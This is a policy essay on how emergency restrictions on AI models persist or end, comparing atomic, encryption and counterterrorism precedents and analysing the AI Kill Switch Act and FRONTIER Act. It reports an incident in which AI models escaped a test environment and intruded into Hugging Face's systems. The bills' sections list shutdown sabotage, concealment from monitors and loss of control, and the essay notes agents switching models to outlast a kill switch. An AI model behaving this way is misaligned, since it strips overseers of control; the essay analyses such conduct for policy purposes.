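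### Owners and users

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government owned the country's fissile material, whereas private companies own the leading AI models and the government is a customer. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, threatened to label the company a security risk if it kept its limits on military use. He said he might instead compel it to supply its models under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing essential industries.

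Private ownership makes AI more like encryption and satellites, whose sellers lobbied for years to loosen the controls. If a government took over the leading developers, it would remove much of that opposition, and its restrictions might then last as long as atomic secrecy has.

Industry may also be less united than it was over encryption. According to Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*, in July 2026 large technology companies signed an open letter against broad or premature restrictions on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, while Anthropic's chief executive called for more regulation of AI. Companies that keep their weights secret could profit from limits on free competing models.

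Wide everyday use can also protect a technology from restrictions, as it protected strong encryption after September 2001. Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and Mondaq's *License To Model* warns that companies outside the United States could lose tools critical to their work. Users will therefore be quick to resist if a popular model is switched off. But people depend only on models they already have, so a restriction imposed before a model's release can last much longer without public protest.

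### Substitutes from abroad

Foreign competition helped end American controls on encryption, and AI faces similar competition. Chinese developers nearly match each leading American model with an open-weight one within months, according to the Carnegie Endowment. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that many American start-ups now build on the Chinese models Kimi and Qwen because they perform well and cost little. The best open models that run on a home computer's graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A control on a given level of capability may therefore have only about a year before foreigners can get that capability elsewhere.

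Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models are a smaller threat than they look, because frontier companies also keep cutting the price of any given level of performance. This is a good argument about who will win customers, but it is less useful to a security official, because a spy or criminal needs only one adequate model that nobody supervises.

The satellite rules showed that foreign substitutes don't guarantee a control will end. A government may also extend the restriction to the substitutes. By July 2026, American officials were debating limits on open-weight models, which could stop American companies from using Kimi, though people in other countries could still download it.

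### How much of the workforce is foreign

The best recent figures come from samples of NeurIPS authors and use the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin. Among those working at American institutions in 2019, 31% had earned that degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in India and Europe, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that the share from Chinese universities was 38% by 2022. The Carnegie Endowment found that it rose another four points by 2025, which would make it roughly 42%.

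Figures for companies are less complete. Immigrants founded or co-founded 25 of the 42 American companies on a 2025 list of top AI start-ups, according to Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025). When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, all 11 researchers it named were immigrants, seven of them born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

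These numbers include green-card holders and American citizens, whom export law would not restrict. Even so, barring foreign staff would probably disrupt the leading laboratories badly, so employers will resist it.

The wartime atomic project also relied on immigrants. Enrico Fermi was working towards the first nuclear reactor when the US government classed him as an enemy alien in December 1941, because he was still an Italian citizen. He then needed permission to travel. The government dropped that status for Italians in October 1942, shortly before elections in which Italian Americans had many votes. German and Japanese citizens remained enemy aliens. Fermi's case suggests that researchers can get exceptions if they are useful to the state, but that a group needs political support to get a restriction lifted.

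Most established Chinese-origin AI researchers in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 who worked there in 2019 and found 87 still there six years later. Ten had moved to Chinese institutions. One of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi.

The share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025, an increase the Carnegie Endowment attributes to better jobs at home and tighter American visa rules. The Hoover Institution notes that China now produces many frontier researchers who never pass through the United States. Keeping Chinese students out of American laboratories will therefore do less and less to slow China. But as newcomers, these students have no American employer to argue for them, so the restrictions may last anyway.

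### How a fixed limit ages

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 to run now will cost about $6 in two years ($1,000 ÷ 13²). These figures cover running models, not training them.

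The price of a given level of AI performance fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-like puzzles and 16- to 19-fold a year on maths. Prices fall fastest when that level is new, by 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. If the decline slowed evenly between those rates, the $1,000 task would cost about $3 after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate of a much slower decline, 3.23-fold a year, for one set of competition maths problems, which would leave the cost at about $96. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. Real work also includes human checking, which may not get cheaper as quickly.

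Suppose a government requires a licence for any model that can find a serious flaw in the software of a power grid. At first only one company has such a model, and each attempt costs $1,000, so an attacker with $60,000 can make 60 attempts. Two years later, if prices fall at the average rate, the attacker can make about 10,000 attempts with the same money, and several other developers also have such models.

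A fixed capability limit must cover more and more people or stop serving its purpose. If officials applied the rule to every model that passes the test, it would cover many more developers and customers, and eventually software that people run at home. If they applied it only to the original company, attackers would use another model. Raising the limit to match the newest models would remove the protection for the power grid that justified the rule, so it makes sense only if the danger has fallen, for instance because engineers have repaired the flaws such models can find.

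A limit on plutonium doesn't become outdated this way, because the amount needed for a bomb changes little from year to year. The limits on encryption key length, which officials raised and then dropped, are a better precedent.

Limits on training computation have a different weakness, which is that they can become outdated as training gets more efficient. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* suggests that the computation needed to train a model to a given level is also falling very fast. Even at a slower, hypothetical rate of tenfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train today would take 10^25 next year and 10^24 the year after. Equally capable models would therefore fall below California's threshold and then the European one. California's threshold is more likely than the European one to stay in law after it stops being useful, because only the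 legislature can change it.

### Are weights or outputs protected speech?

A court can strike down a restriction that nobody in government wants to lift, so it matters whether the First Amendment covers AI models. No court has settled this. When Anthropic won its case against the Pentagon in August 2026, the judge found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. The ruling protects the company's own statements but does not decide whether its models' weights or answers are speech.

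The argument for protecting the publication of model weights starts from the encryption cases, which treated source code as speech. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, two organisations that favour an open internet, led a public comment citing these cases. They warned that export controls on publishing weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue", according to the legal website Lawfare. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) said the June 2026 controls raised the same concerns.

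Mark and Scher think that the code that engineers write to train a model probably counts as speech, but that the model's weights don't. People don't discuss trillions of numbers one by one, and the numbers instruct a machine, as object code does. The appeals panel in Bernstein's case left open whether object code is protected, though Mark and Scher read it as having denied protection. Researchers need a copy of the weights to study how models work, which is a good reason to protect publication for research but a weaker one to protect commercial sales.

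Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to restrict them. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but still upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did. The government could make the same argument about weights that help people attack computers.

The case for protecting outputs is stronger. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) bases this case on the public's right to receive information and on developers' right to make editorial choices, such as what data to train on. The right to receive information does not depend on who is speaking. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request delivery of communist propaganda mailed from abroad. Mark and Scher add that a person who writes with a model's help is still the speaker, even if the model distorts the message.

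Opponents reply that a model has no intention to communicate, and that a noise doesn't become speech just because someone hears it. They also fear that companies would use free speech claims to escape liability for harmful products. AI agents strengthen their case, because breaking into a network is conduct, even if the agent produces text while doing it. Courts could protect the answers people read and still allow limits on what agents do.

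The argument from the reader's rights seems the best of these, because it doesn't depend on a theory of what a model is. It would have helped Americans who lost access in June 2026, but it would be less useful against a restriction that cut off only people abroad. Better checks on users' nationality would therefore make such a restriction harder to challenge.

Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system for new models if developers have procedural safeguards. Secrecy rules for AI research would face a harder test, because courts presume that a ban on publication is unconstitutional unless the threat is direct, immediate and irreparable. But atomic secrecy has lasted 80 years without a final ruling on its constitutionality, so restrictions can last for decades even when their legal basis is weak.

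### Is AI unlike all the precedents?

The best argument that AI is new is that it can do more by itself than earlier controlled technologies could. Plutonium is useless without physicists and engineers, but an AI agent can supply expertise as well as labour, so one stolen model file could replace many of the specialists whom earlier governments tried to control. Hospitals and attackers can use the same model, which makes it hard to separate civilian from military versions. And unlike a satellite, an AI system might act against the wishes of everyone who controls it.

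Mark and Scher add that governments usually regulate after a disaster. The United States created its aviation agency in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. They argue that regulating after a disaster may be too late if the system is more intelligent than people. If so, officials could not take the absence of a disaster as a sign that the emergency was over, and past emergencies would be a poor guide to how long this one might last.

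People have called earlier technologies unique too. In October 1945 President Truman told Congress that atomic energy was "too revolutionary to consider in the framework of old ideas". In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew what they might create. The US government issued strict guidelines in 1976. The feared accidents did not happen, and by the early 1980s the government had exempted most of the experiments from them. Barthold sees the fear of AI as the latest of many panics over new communications technologies.

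This history shows that a claim of uniqueness is weak evidence, but not that the claim is false. Truman had a point about atomic weapons, while the biologists' worst fears proved unfounded. Both claims were reasonable at the time.

The precedents are a better guide to how officials behave than to how dangerous AI is. Even with a new technology, officials will still fear blame for lifting a restriction, and foreigners will still have no vote. The precedents are least reliable on timing, because a satellite rule could stay relevant for 15 years, while a fixed limit on AI capability may be out of date in two.

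| Precedent | Likeness to AI | Difference | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic secrecy | Dangerous knowledge that rivals want | Private companies own the best models, and thousands of researchers publish | Lasting secrecy for unpublished methods, but not for published ones |
| Commercial satellites | Valuable hardware with military uses | Chips improve much faster | Long controls on China, with earlier relief for friendly buyers |
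| Encryption | Easy to copy, widely used and available abroad | Companies can switch off models on their own servers | Fixed limits go out of date, and broad bans on popular models are short |
| NSEERS | Restrictions by nationality | Many AI researchers have powerful employers | Longer restrictions on students than on company staff |
| Select Agent Program | Checks on people with dangerous access | A list of germs ages more slowly than a capability limit | Screening lasts if staff accept it, but its scope needs frequent revision |

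## How can an emergency restriction on AI be made to end?

The controls that the Commerce Department placed on two Anthropic models in June 2026 would have continued indefinitely if officials had done nothing. Most methods of ending emergency restrictions instead make a restriction end or narrow unless somebody acts to keep it. Others make a restriction more expensive to keep or harder to defend. Legislatures have tried several of these methods in counterterrorism laws, with uneven results. In July 2026 members of Congress introduced two bills on emergency orders against AI models. Orders under one bill would expire, while orders under the other could last indefinitely.

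### The Patriot Act's expiry dates

President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Most of the act had no end date, but a sunset clause set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress postponed the deadline twice, by a few weeks each time, and in March 2006 made 14 of the 16 permanent.

The other two powers got a new expiry date. One let investigators follow a suspect who kept changing phones, and the other let them demand business records for terrorism investigations. Congress kept extending both, along with a 2004 power to watch a foreign terrorism suspect who had no known link to any group.

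In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a government contractor, revealed that officials had used the business-records power to collect the records of most Americans' phone calls. The public and some members of Congress had not known about this when Congress renewed the power in 2011. The next deadline, on 1 June 2015, gave critics a chance to press for changes. The three powers lapsed for a day, and Congress restored them in a law that ended the bulk collection. In March 2020 the two houses could not agree on further changes and President Trump threatened a veto, so all three expired. Officials could still use them in investigations that had begun earlier.

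The sunset clause took more than 18 years to end two of the 16 provisions. The other 14 renewals were not necessarily mistakes, since several of them were uncontroversial. The deadline mattered most in 2015, when legislators had learned much more about how officials used one of the powers than they knew in 2006 or 2011.

### Surveillance after its statute expired

The activity a statute authorizes can also continue after the statute expires. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies. It covers nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Congress extended the law briefly twice in April 2026. In June the House left for a recess without passing another extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority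 on path to lapse* (2026). The law lapsed on 12 June.

The collection continued. A special court approves its scope for a year at a time and had last done so in March, and the law lets agencies continue until that approval runs out, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The approval lasts until 17 March 2027. In November the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of messages collected, though he feared that companies might start refusing to comply, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

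A sunset clause on an AI power would also need to end the orders and licences issued under it, or they could outlive it in the same way. The dispute also fits the prediction that people without votes get less relief. Congress cannot agree on whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected messages for information about Americans, but hardly anyone in the debate proposes to stop collecting foreigners' messages.

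### Renewal in Britain, Australia and Canada

Law professor John Ip's *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* (2013) examines expiry dates as a safeguard in counterterrorism laws. In theory, an expiry date gives a legislature a second chance to hold the careful debate it skipped in a crisis.

Britain tried requiring regular renewal in December 2001, when Parliament let the home secretary detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial if the government could not deport them. Parliament renewed the power in 2003 and 2004. In December 2004 the country's highest court ruled that the power discriminated against foreigners, because British suspects posed a similar threat and could not be detained this way. The court could not strike the law down, but its ruling came three months before the next renewal date, and the government let the power lapse. Parliament replaced it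 with control orders, which restricted where suspects could go and whom they could meet, and which also applied to British citizens. Parliament renewed control orders every year until 2011, then replaced them with a milder version.

In *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (2012), Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams concluded that sunset clauses had done little to make Australia's parliament reconsider its anti-terror laws. In 2003 Parliament gave the domestic intelligence agency a power, due to expire after three years, to detain people for questioning even if they were not suspects. In 2006 it extended the power by ten years. The agency never used the detention power, yet Parliament did not repeal it until 2020.

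Two of Canada's 2001 powers, to arrest people preventively and to compel testimony about terrorism, expired after the House of Commons voted 159–124 in February 2007 against renewing them. The Liberals, who had passed the law in government, voted against renewal in opposition. A later Conservative government revived both powers in 2013.

In all three countries, the renewal date ended the emergency measures only when something else had happened, such as a court ruling or a shift in the balance of parties. For AI, one useful change would be to publish test results showing whether a restricted model was still more dangerous than its competitors.

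### The chemical-plant programme

A sunset clause can also end a restriction that nearly everyone wants to keep. In 2006 Congress created a programme to stop terrorists from stealing chemicals or blowing up the plants that hold them. By 2023 it covered about 3,200 sites. Officials inspected the sites and checked whether people with access were on a list of suspected terrorists.

The programme always had an expiry date, and Congress repeatedly extended it. On 25 July 2023 the House voted 409–1 for another two years. With only days left, the Senate needed every member's consent to pass the bill quickly. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican who wanted a separate measure against overlapping federal programmes, objected. The authority expired that week, and Congress had still not restored it two years later.

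The chemical industry itself had asked for renewal. The inspections stopped because one senator could block a fast vote, even though no study had found that the danger had passed. A short deadline on an AI power would carry the same risk. Congress could reduce that risk by guaranteeing a vote before the deadline, so that a restriction would end only if a majority opposed it.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

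The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter form of renewal in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). A president could declare an emergency alone, but only for the week or two that Congress needed to meet. Each further period would last about two months and need a larger vote.

| Stage of the emergency | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| First week or two | President alone |
| Next two months | Majority in Congress |
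| Following two months | 60% |
| Following two months | 70% |
| Every two months after that | 80% |

Emergency powers win votes easily in a real crisis, so Ackerman raises the required majority over time. The House passed the Patriot Act by 357–66, or 84%, which is more than his highest requirement. In December 2005 it voted 251–174 for the bill that made most of the temporary powers permanent. That was 59%, which would have failed at his 60% stage. Members might have voted differently if a defeat had ended the powers at once, so the comparison shows only that support can fall well below the levels Ackerman would require.

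Ackerman's scheme would almost reverse the current American law on national emergencies. A president can now keep an emergency going with the support of about a third of one house of Congress. Under Ackerman's scheme, slightly more than a fifth of either house could end an emergency after about half a year.

The main objection is that if the danger is still real, a small minority could remove the country's protection or demand favours for its votes. David Cole, another law professor, objected to what Ackerman would allow during the emergency, especially the detention of people without evidence against them. A third problem is that officials can avoid these limits by using a different law. South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless parliament extends it, and every extension after the first needs a 60% vote. When Covid arrived in 2020, the government instead declared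 a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it month by month. It lasted two years.

An American official who wanted to restrict an AI model would have the same choice. If declaring an AI emergency required approval from 60% of Congress and an export control letter required only one signature, officials would send the letter rather than seek a declaration.

### Courts, reasons, compensation and narrowing

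Short renewal periods do little to end an emergency power if the officials who want it also renew it. From February 2001, British police could stop and search people in designated areas without suspecting them of anything. Each authorisation lasted up to 28 days, but the police renewed London's continuously for about nine years. In 2009–10, officers carried out about 101,000 of these searches in Britain, and none led to an arrest for a terrorist offence. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the power in January 2010, and the government curtailed it that July.

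Court review helped end that power and the detention of foreign suspects, but it took years. The only known customer lawsuit over the June 2026 controls had produced no ruling by the time the controls ended. Judges can act faster, as they did in some 2025 deportation cases, but they usually defer to officials on whether a danger exists. They are more useful for enforcing a clear rule, such as a deadline or a duty to give notice, than for deciding how dangerous a model is.

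If officials publish their reasons for a restriction, outsiders can check them. The London authorisations were confidential, so most people could not find out when or where they applied. But publishing reasons is not enough to end a restriction, since American presidents publish one every time they renew a national emergency. It would help more if officials had to name a measurable condition for lifting the restriction, for example that a particular attack on the model's safeguards no longer works.

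Compensation would make the government pay the people a restriction harms, which would give an official who keeps it out of fear of blame a reason to end it. It must be prompt to have that effect. Congress did not apologise to Japanese Americans and pay $20,000 to each surviving internee until 1988, more than 40 years after the camps closed. Even prompt payments might not worry the department that issued the order if the money came from the general budget, and a very large bill could deter officials from issuing a justified order. Paying Anthropic for 18 days of lost sales would have been expensive. Compensating foreign students and junior researchers would cost much less and do more good, because they have few other ways to make officials notice the harm.

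Automatic narrowing reduces a restriction in steps without a new decision. In 1995 President Clinton ordered that most historically valuable secret records be declassified automatically after 25 years unless an agency claimed an exemption. Agencies got the first deadline postponed several times, but they released hundreds of millions of pages within a few years. The order did not apply to atomic secrets.

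Export controls on fast computers had no rule for loosening automatically. Between 1998 and 2002, officials raised one important limit from 2 billion to 190 billion theoretical operations a second because ordinary machines kept exceeding it, and each increase required a new decision. An order restricting an AI model could be written to narrow automatically after two weeks, so that it covers only citizens of a few listed countries instead of all foreigners. It could also end once several other models on the market have the same capability, although officials would have to agree on how to test for that.

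### The incident behind the two bills

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased model, had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The models had been working on an internal hacking test, according to Anadolu, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece on Congressman Ted Lieu's website, the models spent four days unchecked on the internet.

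On 23 July, two days after the disclosure, Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day. That bill grew out of a June draft, so it was not simply a reaction to the incident.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company if it has an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, offers that system to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company would have to keep the ability to stop a model, cut off users or suspend particular accounts, and would have 15 days to report a serious incident.

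The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would first consult the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. Four kinds of event count:

- sabotage of an instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
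- concealment by the system of its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these events counts if it happens during structured testing. The order must be proportionate, and the bill lists milder measures for regulators to consider, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

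A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force meanwhile. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

The bill does not limit how long an order may last. The secretary would not have to renew it, state what would end it, or lift it when the danger had passed. The bill requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline for it. Like the June controls, orders under the bill would therefore continue by default.

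### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the power to the commerce secretary, who could use it before any incident had happened. The secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm would have to come from a single event in which the model helps with certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or evades control.

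An order could stop all work on a model or only some uses, and could apply only to certain categories of people. It would take effect in two stages, starting with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary judgement and lasts at most 45 days. The secretary must first give the developer a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there is no time. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and the secretary has 30 days to decide. If the developer requests a hearing, the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision, if that is sooner than the 45-day limit.

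To continue the restriction after the first 45 days, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings. The final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. Without a renewal, the restriction could therefore last at most 135 days (45 + 90).

Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once those conditions are met or the risk is no longer imminent. If the developer asks for an order to be lifted, the secretary has 14 days to answer. Final orders and renewals must be made public, though parts may be redacted. Each violation could cost $10 million per day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

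These rules are much better than an open-ended order, but the bill does not limit the number of renewals. The same secretary also makes each new finding, much as British officials kept renewing the London searches. Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds, so a developer might lose six weeks of business under an order that no judge had examined.

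### Support, objections and prospects

Rep. Ted Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that the government needs clear authority and a process for shutting down a dangerous system. By August he was urging Congress to pass the "AI Kill Switch" bill within the year because AI agents were already hacking companies without authorization, according to his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The June controls support his point about process, because officials relied on an export law that Congress had not written for the purpose.

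*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues more generally that governments should prepare flexible powers in advance, because hiring experts and designing lawful authorities takes years, and an unprepared government is likely to panic and regulate harshly or badly. It also warns that regulation is hard to change once it exists. This is a good reason to write the expiry rules before the first emergency, when officials do not yet have a particular order to defend.

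Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use a kill switch quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He told Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, that companies might do the minimum the law requires instead of competing on safety. He also fears abuse, since a power to switch off a communications technology is a power over speech. His point about speed is strongest for an attack that lasts minutes, whereas the July incident apparently lasted days.

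Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that the proposals leave dangerously unclear who would decide, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The two bills do specify who would decide, but one gives the power to the Department of Homeland Security and the other to the Department of Commerce. If Congress passed both, the two departments could issue orders about the same model under different rules.

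Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, says an AI agent can keep running after its model is switched off. An agent consists of a model and a small program that directs it, and the program can switch to another company's model. In USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, he says that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to work. An agent's ability to switch models also affects how long an order lasts. If a rogue agent carries on with a different model, officials can't identify when the danger ended, and they may keep the first model switched off just in case.

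Neither bill had passed a committee by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which sponsors would have to reintroduce the bills. Trahan had also outlined a version of the FRONTIER Act that would let states keep stricter rules, but had not published its text.

Democrats will control both houses in January, with 56 of the 100 senators, according to Lau and colleagues. That is fewer than the 60 usually needed to end debate on a bill, and far fewer than the two thirds needed to override a veto. President Trump has resisted measures that could hinder the industry and encouraged it to police itself, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Both bills have Republican sponsors, so they could pass, but an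 emergency could easily come before either became law.

### The June controls under each bill

Suppose both bills had been law on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The known trigger for the letter was a report that researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards.

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably have given homeland security no power to act. The model had not resisted a shutdown, concealed anything or caused the required damage. It had done what its users asked, which is hard to call a loss of control. Anthropic could also have argued that the bill did not cover the model because it was released on 9 June 2026 and so had earned nothing in 2025, unless earlier Claude models count as the same technology.

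If the secretary had issued an order anyway, Anthropic would have had until 14 June to ask for reconsideration. If the secretary had not answered by 19 June, the request would have counted as refused. Anthropic would have had until 11 August to go to court. Unless one of these challenges succeeded, the order would have lasted until the secretary chose to end it. The bill would not have stopped Commerce from sending its export control letter, and the commerce secretary would still have ended those controls on 30 June.

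Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could have issued a provisional order if he judged that the models posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on the first day, a decision would have been due by 12 July and the order would have lapsed by 19 July. Without a hearing, it would have lapsed on 27 July. The secretary could have extended it only by issuing a final order. A final order issued on 27 July would have lasted until 25 October, and a renewal could have extended it to 23 January 2027.

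| | Controls of June 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary |
| Trigger | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Incident that has happened | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Automatic end | None | None | 45 days, then 90 days after a final order |
| Renewal | Not needed | Not needed | New finding every 90 days |
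| Conditions for lifting | None published | None required | Stated in the order |
| End on the June facts | 30 June, by the commerce secretary | Probably no order | 27 July at the latest, unless the secretary issued a final order |

The real controls ended before any of the FRONTIER Act's automatic deadlines, so those deadlines would not have shortened them, but the bill's other rules might have. Anthropic could have asked on 12 June for the order to be lifted, and the secretary would have had to answer by 26 June. He would also have had to say at the start what Anthropic needed to fix. Anthropic says that other models could write the same exploit code. If so, it could have argued that Fable 5 did not meet the bill's definition, which requires a model to offer help that is "not publicly available".

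The bill would also have weakened the government's bargaining position. The secretary would have had to lift the order once the imminent risk was gone, whether or not Anthropic promised to cooperate on future models. He could not have issued another provisional order for the same activity unless the facts were materially different, whereas in June he kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises.

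These time limits depend on officials using the new power instead of an old one. Under the FRONTIER Act, no part of the government may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the Act's procedure, and a developer could sue to enforce that. But officials gave a different reason in the June letter, the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. If they gave that reason again, they could argue that the limits did not apply and send another letter with no end date. To close this gap, Congress would have to apply the same time limits to export control letters about AI models.
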